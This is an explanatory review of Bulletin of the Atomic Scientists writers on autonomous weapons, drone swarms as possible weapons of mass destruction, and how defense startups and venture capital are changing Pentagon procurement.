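# Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists writers on defense startups and autonomous weapons

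## What has the Bulletin published on autonomous weapons and defense startups?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit media organization in Chicago that publishes a free website and a bimonthly magazine about human-made dangers. Its founders in 1945 were Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the first atomic weapons. It covers nuclear risk, climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies, including biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Over the past decade or so it has published dozens of pieces on military AI, many of them about weapons that pick their own targets. More recently it has also covered the technology companies and investors now selling to the Pentagon.

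### Who speaks for the magazine

Outside experts write most of these pieces and express their own views, whether the magazine labels a piece "Analysis" or "Opinion." In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, labeled "Analysis," Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could help set off a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information.

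The magazine also does its own reporting. *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (2026), by longtime editor John Mecklin, traces the ties between two congressional committees and more than 100 defense contractors, consultants and lobbyists. The magazine sometimes brings in an outside reporter, such as Bernice Yeung for *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Yeung credits some of her figures on campaign money to "a Bulletin analysis," so the magazine has more of a stake in those numbers than in a contributor's opinion.

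Only the Doomsday Clock statement represents the Bulletin's institutional position. The Clock shows how close the Bulletin's Science and Security Board judges humanity to be to catastrophe, represented by midnight. The board resets the Clock each year and publishes its reasons. On January 27, 2026, it set the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than the year before.

The *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists devotes about a paragraph of its section on disruptive technologies to military AI. The board lists military uses of AI that include logistics, planning, cybersecurity, autonomous systems, and command and control. It considers logistics and planning relatively benign, but is troubled by command and control, meaning software that feeds into a decision to use weapons, especially nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command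 had recently said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use, but that AI might be part of the systems that advise that person. The board replies that relying too heavily on a black box, a system whose workings its users cannot inspect, could be a serious danger even with a human in the loop. It also faults the US administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety, and says other major powers also favor innovation over caution.

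The Bulletin's institutional view of drone swarms is almost entirely missing there. Autonomous systems get two words in a list, and private companies appear as AI lobbyists, media platforms and owners of Starlink satellites, but never as weapons makers. Any case the magazine makes about swarms and startups comes from individual writers.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An **autonomous weapon** is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the US Defense Department's wording, which *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes. The department includes weapons that a human supervises and can override.

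A **drone swarm** is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their behavior towards a common aim. Three hundred drones flying preset paths in a light show are not a swarm, and neither are thirty drones flown by thirty pilots. A **loitering munition** is a drone that waits over an area and then destroys a target by crashing into it. The term doesn't specify who or what picks the target.

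Three small drones carrying explosives could each attack a truck parked at the edge of a field in a different way. A pilot steers the first drone into the truck by watching its video, and the attack probably fails if jamming cuts the radio link. With the second, the pilot marks the truck on the screen and software steers the last stretch. Jamming may no longer save the truck, but a person still picked it. With the third, nobody has seen the truck. Someone outlines the field on a map and launches the drone, and its software identifies the truck and selects it as a target. Only the third drone is an autonomous weapon, though all three might look identical on the ground and might be loitering munitions.

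The last case is no longer hypothetical. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that came down on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. AI identified the targets, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A manufacturer has reasons to overstate what such drones can do, so a second source would be useful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also calls the ten drones a swarm, but they count as one in the sense used here only if they coordinated rather than each searching for targets alone.

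Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target but depended on a map that humans had drawn. The map limits where a mistake can happen, but the drone still chooses the target, so it counts as autonomous.

Governments have had trouble drawing this line since they began discussing it. When 118 countries met in Geneva in April 2015 to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems," the phrase still had no official definition (Gubrud 2015). The chair of the previous year's meeting, who coined the phrase, assured Gubrud that the word "lethal" did not exclude robots with Tasers and pepper spray, or weapons meant only for vehicles or buildings, from the discussion.

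### Holland Michel's complaint about language

Arthur Holland Michel, a writer and researcher who specializes in drones and military AI, thinks vocabulary is still a large part of the trouble eleven years later. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) criticizes the phrase "meaningful human control," the principle by which states try to separate acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. He objects to the word "meaningful" but accepts "human" and "control."

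Holland Michel objects that the word "control" is both vague and passive. People who want a total ban take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would stretch it to cover an engineer who wrote the targeting code years before the battle. Under the second reading, the drone that found the truck by itself was under human control all along. The word is passive because a military can satisfy it by having a chain of command and a way to intervene, without anyone being obliged to use them. He compares this to a kill switch that nobody ever touches. The Clock statement raises much the same worry about nuclear command, where a human could be in the loop but rely too heavily on the machine.

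Holland Michel proposes "mindful" human control instead. A mindful user is present and undistracted, and makes a deliberate judgment about the target and its surroundings. The user also practices what researchers on human-machine interaction call metacognition, which means being aware of one's own state of mind, including whether one is tired, biased towards seeing a certain kind of person as a threat, or missing information needed for the decision. Holland Michel cites a growing body of research suggesting that heavy use of AI weakens this ability. Designers can counter this with "cognitive forcing," an interface that makes users think before they can act. His example is a weapon that requires its operator to confirm through other sources that no civilians are near a potential target before approving the attack.

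Holland Michel's account of the problem seems stronger than his solution. He calls mindfulness a "measurable" standard but offers no way to measure it. An investigator can establish whether a weapon had an override, but would find it much harder to establish whether its operator was paying attention. One reader commented under the essay that armies would bypass the idea whenever it slowed them down. The forced cross-check is the most useful part of the proposal, because a rule could require it and an inspector could look for it.

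In that example, though, the operator approves an attack on a particular target. If every attack needs such approval, the weapon no longer chooses its targets, and mindful control amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons as defined above. If the operator may instead be mindful once, at launch, about which field to outline and when, the earlier problem with the truck remains. Holland Michel doesn't say which he means, and the governments in Geneva are stuck on the same question. He concedes that it may be too late to change the official phrase, and suggests using mindfulness to judge whether control was meaningful, including after something has gone wrong.

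### The other main writers

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher affiliated with George Mason University's Schar School of Policy and Government, is the Bulletin's most persistent writer on drone swarms, and argues that large armed swarms could amount to weapons of mass destruction. He has also followed reports of autonomous weapons in combat, first the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that may have attacked retreating soldiers in Libya, and later a loitering munition in Ukraine. The Bulletin's summaries of those essays qualify their claims with "may" or "if," so citing them as settled fact overstates them.

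Maaike Verbruggen, an arms-control researcher who co-wrote a 2017 survey of autonomy in weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, doubts that militaries are close to using swarms in earnest. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who became an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, approaches swarms as a question of tactics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists his "How swarming will change warfare" under its drone heading, along with Sara Goudarzi's more recent piece on how cheap drones are changing war.

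Unlike the other writers, Yeung says little about how the weapons work. She writes about money and procurement, particularly how Silicon Valley firms and their investors changed the way the Pentagon buys. She is managing editor of the Investigative Reporting Program at UC Berkeley's journalism school. The magazine discloses that she is party to a copyright settlement with Anthropic, an AI company that appears in her story, and had not yet received any money from the settlement.

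### The case that AI weapons could spare civilians

The Bulletin publishes more than warnings about autonomous weapons. In January 2020 it published "Killer robots reconsidered" by Larry Lewis, who had advised the State Department on civilian protection under President Obama and served on the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Slashdot's *Killer Robots Reconsidered* carries a long extract in which Lewis writes that supporters of a UN ban are "in some respects raising a false alarm."

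Lewis bases his argument on an analysis of more than 1,000 real incidents in which civilians died. He found two general kinds of mistake. Military personnel either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants and attacked them. Software that reads sensor data might catch some of these mistakes. Lewis also describes a munition that uses its own sensors to search for its intended target and deactivates itself if it can't find it. He argues that using it in place of a conventional air bombardment would put fewer civilians at risk.

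This argument deserves a serious answer, because people do kill civilians by mistake, and a critic of autonomous weapons has to compare them with real soldiers and pilots. But the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Human performance leaves room for improvement, but a thousand human errors don't show that a machine would make fewer, and a machine can also miss a child or mistake a farmer for a fighter. The self-deactivating munition looks good next to a bombardment, but that is a generous comparison, and it might look worse next to a pilot who is watching the truck on video.

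Lewis gives a good reason to use AI in targeting but a weaker one to remove the human, because most of what Lewis wants from AI doesn't require a weapon that chooses its own targets. A commenter on Slashdot suggested that a person could pick the target and the weapon would fire only if the software confirmed the choice. The commenter also warned that people may grow careless once they expect the machine to catch their mistakes, and Holland Michel has the same fear.

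Others had dissented before him. In 2015, after AI researchers called for a ban in an open letter that Stephen Hawking endorsed, the magazine ran a debate titled *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, with authors from Brazil, India and the United States. Chansoria (2015) argued for regulation that would limit how lethal such weapons could be. She thought that a ban was unlikely, and that the weapons might be ethical if their collateral damage was proportionate to their contribution to peace and security. Another participant objected that neither Chansoria nor Paulo Santos, who also preferred regulation, had defined what they proposed to regulate.

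### Coverage of the companies

The magazine began covering defense startups, young companies that develop military technology to sell to governments, much later. Palantir, now a large public company, sells battlefield software. Anduril makes autonomous weapons, and Shield AI makes software that flies aircraft without a pilot. Klare (2023) reported in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, a Pentagon initiative to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years.

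A search of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for "autonomous weapon" returned articles from as late as September 2025, but none of their headlines or summaries mentions Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI, or Replicator. Some of the articles may mention them in the body text, and other search terms might turn up more. The Bulletin seems to have published few pieces focused on these firms, and the clear examples date from the summer of 2026. Yeung's July investigation discusses Palantir and Anduril at length and Replicator briefly, but does not seem to discuss Shield AI. Mecklin's piece on Congress and the defense industry followed on August 17.

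The Bulletin will probably publish more on this subject, since its new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger, works on it. She discussed her book on big technology companies and war in PBS News' *'Valley of Death' reveals how tech companies are replacing traditional defense contractors* (2026), broadcast on October 1. A month later, Weinberger and Panter (2026), in *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes*, considered what happens when a military depends on technologies it doesn't own. That essay appeared in War on the Rocks, a national security site, and doesn't commit the Bulletin to any position.

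## Can a drone swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

On April 5, 2021, the Bulletin published *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm*. Kallenborn argued that a large enough swarm could kill as many people as the atomic bomb did at Nagasaki, though he said most swarms would fall far short of this. About a year earlier, Kallenborn (2020) had developed the idea at length in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, written for a US Air Force research center, with definitions that the essay mostly leaves out.

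### The argument

Kallenborn's premise is that making a swarm is mainly a programming problem. Drones are easy to get, and the Islamic State built some from plywood and duct tape. The hard part is making them work together, which requires a way to communicate and "task allocation algorithms," the rules for which drone does which job. Once someone has written that code, others can copy it.

Kallenborn's main evidence is a test of small unarmed drones called Perdix. In October 2016 the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office released 103 of them from fighter jets over China Lake, California. They gathered into a formation, crossed the test area and formed up again. According to GovConWire, a news site for government contractors, the drones made decisions collectively and were "self-healing," meaning the group rearranges itself when it loses a member. Engineering students at MIT had designed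 the swarm using only commercial components. Kallenborn reasons that if students can do this, the technology will spread around the world.

Kallenborn then notes that India had just paraded what it called a swarm of 75 drones and wanted more than 1,000, and that the US Naval Postgraduate School was exploring swarms of a million. He argues that a swarm too big for people to direct would have to choose its own targets, and that it would choose some of them badly because software can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. He considers mass harm and this lack of control the two characteristics of a weapon of mass destruction.

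The claim covers only what he calls armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, whose drones both move and pick targets without human control. He uses the example of a gun turret on Antarctic sea ice to explain why both conditions are needed. A turret that chooses its own targets threatens nobody there, but if someone put it on wheels, it could roll into a research station.

"Weapon of mass destruction" has no agreed meaning. Kallenborn cites a review that found 20 definitions within the US government alone. So he asks why people set these weapons apart, and finds three reasons: how many people they kill, how indiscriminately they kill, and the unusual means by which they do it, such as disease or radiation. Swarms don't meet the third, because their bullets and explosives are ordinary, but he thinks the first two are enough for them to qualify. That is a judgment call, and he accepts that an agency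 whose job is to supply protective gear would have no reason to take on swarms.

### Where 39,000 comes from

Kallenborn writes in the essay that a swarm would need only 39,000 armed drones to reach "Nagasaki levels of potential harm," but he doesn't show how he got the number. His Air Force study puts the deaths at Nagasaki between 39,000 and 80,000. He seems to have taken the low end and assumed that each drone kills one person.

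The figure of 39,000 drones assumes that every drone gets through. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who takes the mass-destruction threat seriously, notes that 75 percent of some types of drones never reach their targets. If one in four arrives, the attacker needs 39,000 ÷ 0.25, or 156,000 drones. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, says Russian jamming at first neutralized 90 percent of Ukraine's drones. At that rate, the attacker needs 390,000. Kallenborn notes that the total could be lower if each explosion hurt several people. If one in four drones arrives and each arrival kills four people, the attacker needs 39,000 again.

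Factories could probably make 156,000 drones. Kallenborn (2024), in *A Plague on the Horizon*, cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, which adds up to 156,000 in less than sixteen months. Getting them all to one city at the same time looks much harder. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes the Jiu Tian, a Chinese aircraft that can reportedly carry up to 100 small drones. Delivering 156,000 that way would take at least 1,560 flights, whereas a single bomber carried the Nagasaki bomb.

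Kallenborn's argument may not depend on the comparison with Nagasaki, though. In a talk for *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, an event at the terrorism research center START, he also compared swarms to chemical weapons and to biological weapons that don't spread from person to person. A chemical weapon can kill far fewer people than an atomic bomb and still count as a weapon of mass destruction, so a swarm that killed a few thousand could reasonably be called one too.

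### One error in a thousand

Kallenborn also supposes that a well-tested autonomous weapon has just a 0.1 percent risk of hitting the wrong target. If each drone strikes once and mistakes are independent, 39,000 drones would make an expected 39,000 × 0.001 = 39 wrong strikes. With 1,000 drones, the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. The 0.1 percent rate is hypothetical, and the true rate in battle could be much higher.

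One drone's mistake can spread through a swarm because the drones share information. Kallenborn later gives the example of a drone that mistakes a school bus for an enemy tank and attacks it, and other drones follow. If every original error drew in ten more drones, 39 wrong strikes would become 429. He also describes a failure in which each drone reports accurately but the swarm as a whole gets the enemy's location wrong.

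In the extreme case, the whole swarm makes one shared decision, with one chance in a thousand of getting it wrong. The average is still 39 wrong strikes per attack, but 999 attacks in 1,000 would have none, and in the remaining one all 39,000 drones would go after the wrong target. Testing would probably miss this, since there is about a 90 percent chance that a hundred trial runs would all go well.

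Sharing information could also prevent errors, though Kallenborn considers only how it could do harm. A second drone on the far side of the road might see the bus windows and correct the first. Whether communication helps depends on whether the software checks another drone's report before acting on it.

Kallenborn's definition has a bigger problem. Thirty-nine mistaken strikes would be terrible, but they wouldn't be mass destruction, and the attack that kills 39,000 people is deliberate, with drones sent to a city to kill its inhabitants. Better target recognition might make that attack worse. Kallenborn himself warns that a genocidal state could have drones pick out victims by visible ethnic traits, which requires software that is good at telling people apart. Yet his definition excludes a swarm that could reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers.

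Choussat's argument avoids this problem. An army's drone must spare its own side, see through camouflage and find the weak points of armored vehicles, and he thinks humans are still needed for that. An attacker who doesn't care which people die doesn't need most of these abilities. Drones could therefore become capable of mass killing before armies can trust them in battle. This seems a better argument than the one from error rates, but it is still a forecast. Choussat cites demonstrations of separate abilities, such as navigating indoors, but no test of the complete weapon.

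### Why not 39,000 rifles?

Kallenborn says a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties because its owner can always add drones. The same is true of rifles and mortars. Kallenborn himself raises this kind of objection to the UN's 1946 definition of weapons of mass destruction, which he thinks would include everything "from handguns to tanks."

To avoid it, he must also claim that autonomy removes the limit set by the number of operators. An army with 39,000 rifles needs 39,000 soldiers willing to fire them, and piloted drones need pilots, whom the US Air Force already struggles to recruit and keep. A weapon that finds its own targets needs neither a soldier to fire it nor a pilot. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny killer drones, made this point when he told the Bulletin that "you can launch as many as you want."

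Preprogrammed drones don't need pilots either. In a shorter version of his argument for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn illustrates how easily swarms scale with Intel's drone light shows, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. But light shows are not swarms, as he concedes about the 2018 Olympics show in a note to his Air Force study. They are evidence that thousands of drones can fly at once, but not that the drones can find people who move and hide, which is where autonomy would matter.

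Even then, the drones wouldn't have to communicate with each other. If 39,000 of them each searched for targets independently, several might pursue the same person, but the attacker would still need no pilots. Kallenborn allows for this in the study, saying that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties might qualify as a weapon of mass destruction. His argument is strongest as a warning about cheap autonomous weapons in very large numbers, whether or not they form a swarm.

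### Verbruggen's doubts

Two months before Kallenborn's essay appeared, Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, told readers not to expect drone swarms soon. She disagrees with him about how hard the first step is. Journalists had reported swarms in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, but Verbruggen says that people were flying those drones remotely or had programmed them in advance, and that no true swarm had yet been used in battle. She also thinks that Perdix fell short of a full swarm, and that the drones in a recent Indian demonstration, probably the one Kallenborn cites, didn't interact at all.

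Her reasons are practical. Communicating with a swarm takes a lot of bandwidth while the drones are also using the airwaves to exchange data with each other. Small, cheap drones have little room for batteries, processors, radios and sensors. A commander would find it hard to keep track of so many machines. Most research took place in simulations or laboratories, and outdoor tests used a few drones on simple missions.

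One of those tests belonged to Golden Horde, a US military program to make bombs cooperate after release. In December 2020, researchers tested two weapons, which chose between behaviors from a preset playbook and hit the wrong target. A failure with so few weapons supports Verbruggen's view that the technology was immature and Kallenborn's view that such weapons would be unreliable. But one early test is weak evidence about what such weapons can do six years later.

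Her statement that nobody had used a swarm in battle was soon out of date. According to Kallenborn's 2024 paper, Israel used one in Gaza in May 2021 to find Hamas militants and pass on their locations for later attacks. That swarm scouted for other weapons rather than choosing and killing targets itself.

### Swarms in 2026

Combat swarms are still small. The Cipher Brief, citing The Wall Street Journal in 2025, says Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the London defense think tank RUSI, Robert Tollast finds no swarming on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Kryzhanivska (2026) interviewed Swarmer in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* and found clear progress, but nobody willing to predict when swarms would be used on a serious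 scale.

American tests have also been modest. On January 8, 2026, troops in Florida flew four drones, some carrying live explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, with one drone leading the other three. A defense official called it the first armed swarm on US soil but wouldn't say whether it used AI, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). A June trial on Salisbury Plain in England involved more autonomy, with swarms picking out targets in woodland by themselves, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026).

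The number of drones per operator has changed much more. Tollast recalls a 2007 study that predicted one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, and says the figure is now 100. He also says better software has reduced interference between drones' signals, which was one of Verbruggen's main worries. In January 2026 Chinese state television said a single soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). EurAsian Times (2026) puts the figure at 96 for another Chinese system. DroneXL advises caution about the 200-drone claim. The footage shows researchers watching the status of several drones on one screen, which is easier than judging what each is about to attack.

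If the Chinese figure is right, 195 people could direct 39,000 drones, and 780 could direct 156,000. That weakens Kallenborn's claim that only full autonomy makes such numbers possible, but those people wouldn't necessarily be able to choose the targets. An operator who spent ten seconds checking each of 200 targets would need 33 minutes, and Choussat says a small drone with an explosive charge usually flies for about 15. Some of the drones would run out of power before their turn, or the operator would stop checking. The Pentagon is continuing to develop software for directing mixed fleets. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes an officer who said it puts the operator "at the center." With hundreds of drones in the air, the operator may have less control over the decisions than that phrase suggests.

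Defenses have improved as well. In an August 2025 test in Indiana, a microwave weapon called Leonidas brought down 49 drones at once by overloading their circuits. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that such weapons need a lot of energy and work only at short range, so other defenses have to thin out the swarm first. Defenders can't stop an autonomous drone by jamming a pilot's signal, but they can try to jam the radio links between drones in a swarm. Military bases will get most of this equipment. Choussat expects cities to remain exposed, partly because buildings block microwaves.

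### Has Kallenborn changed his mind?

He repeated his main claim in a 2024 paper for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calling swarms "potential future weapons of mass destruction" and citing both earlier works. He seems not to have publicly revised the claim since.

He has become more cautious about how fast swarms will spread. In 2021 he called global proliferation "virtually inevitable." In 2024 he still thought it likely, but expected it to be slow and uneven, with some countries never building advanced swarms. He now writes more about logistics, such as carrying 10,000 drones to the battlefield, perhaps on a large mothership that the enemy can destroy with everything aboard, and replacing those that are lost. He still cites the MIT students, but only to show that a simple swarm is feasible.

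This is closer to what he first wrote. The 2020 study called drone-to-drone coordination "a significant technical challenge" and expected only advanced militaries to manage sophisticated swarms in the near term. It also judged swarms a poor substitute for nuclear weapons as a deterrent, because many defenses might work against them. The Bulletin essay, by far the most alarming of the three, omits that judgment.

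## Does commercial money push weapons towards autonomy faster than is safe?

Kallenborn expected swarms to spread partly because anyone can buy the parts. Yeung's July 2026 investigation for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists instead describes how technology companies and their investors persuaded the Pentagon to buy faster and with fewer rules. The obvious worry to take from her article is that this has made weapons more autonomous or less safe, and some of the critics she quotes share it. Yeung doesn't say so outright, and she thinks it is too early to see the broad effects of the latest changes.

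For commercial money to make weapons less safe, it has to change how the Pentagon buys, and the new way of buying has to change what the weapons do or how carefully anyone tests them. Yeung has good evidence for the first change but very little for the second.

### Why investors want a faster Pentagon

A venture capital fund collects money from pension funds, insurers and rich individuals, spreads it over many young companies, and tries to cash out within ten to twelve years. Most of the companies fail or do nothing special. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, cites an estimate that 6 percent of deals bring in 60 percent of the returns, and says most funds aim for three to five times what they invested. If a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies and wants $300 million back, six of them have to supply $180 million, or $30 million each, which is thirty times the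 investment. If the fund wants five times its money, each of the six has to return fifty times the investment.

Defense used to be a bad place to look for that kind of growth. Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, quotes trade press reports that an investor who sells a startup to a big defense contractor normally gets a multiple of one or two, compared with ten or fifteen in software. So the startup has to grow until it can sell shares to the public, which it can't do while its main customer takes two years to sign a contract. Schwarz concludes that investors have to get that customer to change.

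Schwarz also thinks that investors' pressure to grow tends to make companies overpromise and tolerate mistakes, and that officials start to talk the same way. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, told an event held by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars," as long as nobody broke the law or violated the Constitution. The remark is striking from a senior official, but it is weak evidence about how the Pentagon tests weapons. Two of Schwarz's main examples of the damage, Uber and the failed medical AI company Babylon Health, are also civilian.

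Growth does not require autonomy either. An investor can profit as much from a satellite as from a drone that picks its own targets. The best reason to expect companies to favour autonomy is probably that software costs little to copy, while pilots take time to train. Testing that idea would require figures on what the startups sell, but Schwarz's figures are mostly about how much money they raise.

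### What Yeung counted

Venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures that Yeung cites. Schwarz reports that US investment rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022. Either investment fell between 2022 and 2024 or the two sources count different things, and neither counts only weapons.

Yeung also gives figures for nine AI companies. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for work with them in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. The companies' spending on defense lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees gave about 60 percent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy.

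The article doesn't name the nine, but each had recently won an award from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office or owned a large stake in a company that had. Its illustration shows the logos of Meta, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, which may be most of the list. Those are general AI companies, and it is unclear whether the nine include Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The Intercept (2026) quotes Pentagon contracts with four AI companies that list "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" as areas of work. Some of the $5.8 billion may therefore go towards weapons that choose targets, but the total doesn't show how much.

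The choice of companies also tends to exaggerate the trend in lobbying. Firms that have just won Pentagon awards will nearly always lobby on defense more than they did ten years ago, when some of them may not have existed. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021. A fairer test would include companies that lobbied but won no awards. The newcomers are also copying the methods of an older industry that has much more money. Yeung says the five biggest contractors spend on a scale of hundreds of millions, and *Profits of War*, by Hartung and Semler, treats lobbying, donations and the revolving door as standard tools of the arms business.

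The movement of people between industry and government is easier to document. Michael Obadal of Anduril became under secretary of the Army, and Michael Kratsios of Scale AI became the president's science adviser. Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors. Christian Brose went from running the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee to Anduril. Pentagon contracts with AI companies have also grown exponentially, with Palantir and Anduril in the lead, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

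### How an Other Transaction agreement works

An Other Transaction agreement is a Pentagon purchasing agreement exempt from many standard contracting rules. In a Commercial Solutions Opening, the Pentagon publishes a problem, such as finding vehicles while the enemy is jamming radio links, and invites ideas. A startup whose software lets a drone find vehicles without a pilot could answer with slides and a video. The process counts as a competition even though nobody submits a formal bid.

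The deal must then qualify under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It qualifies if at least one "nontraditional" defense contractor takes part to a significant extent, if sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost, or if a senior official finds exceptional circumstances. The startup meets the first condition on its own, and Lockheed Martin could meet it by including the startup in its deal.

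Next the two sides negotiate from a "blank sheet of paper," in the words of *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The startup doesn't have to build the special accounting system that ordinary defense contracts require, and it can bargain over who owns the software and the data.

If the startup won the prototype deal competitively and completes the project successfully, the Pentagon can order the drone in quantity without inviting rivals, even if it left production out of the original request. Congress added this power in the defense act for 2016. It matters to startups because many run out of money in the "Valley of Death," the gap between a working prototype and a steady contract. For a production order above $100 million, a senior official must notify Congress and state in writing that the arrangement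 is essential to critical national security objectives.

The agreements mostly reduce scrutiny of money. Officials see less of the contractor's costs, losing companies have little chance to protest, and the public can't look up the agreements in the usual spending database. The Pentagon's policy on testing and reviewing autonomous weapons still applies, since nothing in the section of the Code on prototypes waives it. But a poorly written agreement could do harm indirectly. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, told Yeung that such an agreement makes it hard to hold a contractor accountable for performance. If a startup's software mistook a school bus for a tank, the Pentagon would want a contract that requires the startup to fix the software.

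Jumping straight into production seems to be less common than the attention it gets suggests. The Pentagon committed $62.9 billion through these agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2024, and GAO found that 90 percent of it went to prototypes. Of 18 weapon programs GAO looked at, which it says don't represent all the others, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts without using the shortcut, and only two planned to use it. The real total is uncertain because the records are poor. For fiscal 2023, the Pentagon listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes by this route, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts.

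A lot of the money goes to old companies. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon received $8.2 billion directly over those four years. GAO's examples of large production agreements are a Microsoft headset for soldiers, a computer system for background checks and a rifle sight. The headset deal was once worth up to $21.9 billion, but the Army cut the program back after hardware and software problems. The program shows the risk of going into production too soon, though not with a weapon that chooses its own targets.

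Software may be the exception. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these agreements the default for the Pentagon's software programs, and software turns a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon. A supplier could perhaps make drones the military already owns autonomous by updating their software. If faster buying does lead to more autonomy, the evidence should be easiest to find in software programs.

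### What the companies say

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames the military's slow suppliers on a 1993 Pentagon dinner at which officials told contractors to expect deep cuts. He says dozens of firms then merged into five and Silicon Valley turned to serving consumers, while China caught up. He wants speed, competition and deregulation. Brose, now Anduril's chief strategy officer, describes service members using a dozen chat windows and copying information by hand between machines, which is slow and causes errors. Trae Stephens, an Anduril cofounder and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, argues that investment in defense technology helps "deter unnecessary wars."

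All three men profit if the Pentagon agrees with them, but they are right that it buys slowly, and people with less to gain say the same. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) recall how the Pentagon rushed armored trucks to Iraq and Afghanistan, where casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. Buying the trucks slowly would have led to more deaths. But Hicks and Sherman also point out that the program used only proven technology. Software that picks targets in a war zone is far less proven than an armored truck.

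The arguments also justify less than the companies need them to. Brose's example of the chat windows is a reason to connect the military's computers, but connecting them doesn't require weapons that choose their own targets. Stephens's point about deterrence depends on the weapons working, and an enemy who learns that a rushed weapon doesn't work will fear it less. China's progress is the strongest reason to hurry, but it would justify autonomy only where relying on a person's decision would mean losing the battle, as it sometimes might when communications are jammed.

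Kendall, whose new book is called *Lethal Autonomy*, considers the question from the government's side. He told Yeung that militaries adopt any technology that gives them an advantage, and that the task is to manage it and apply the laws of war. If he is right, blocking the investors would mostly change who builds autonomous weapons, because militaries would still want them.

### The Pentagon wanted autonomy first

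Autonomy in weapons is much older than the startups. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis system, the Army's Patriot air defenses and the Harpy loitering munition, all of which can attack under set conditions without a human firing each shot. They follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can in principle specify everything they will do. Engineers can't do this for newer AI systems. Commercial companies are probably more responsible for the shift from fixed rules to AI than for autonomy itself.

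In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a directive on autonomous weapons. Mark Gubrud argued in a 2013 essay for the Bulletin that it would speed up their development, though many people read it as a restraint. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control reprints the essay as *US killer robot policy*. The directive allowed work on weapons meant to target people by machine decision alone if three senior officials approved, and in an urgent case they could waive everything except the legal review. Gubrud thought the policy overrode long resistance inside the military and showed vendors that the Pentagon was serious. He also warned that a system that finds and ranks targets for a human operator might need only a trivial change to work without one.

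The Pentagon had stated its interest in autonomy before most defense startups arrived. Carter signed the directive in 2012, three years before he flew to Stanford to court Silicon Valley, and Schwarz dates the thaw between venture capital and defense to the mid-2010s.

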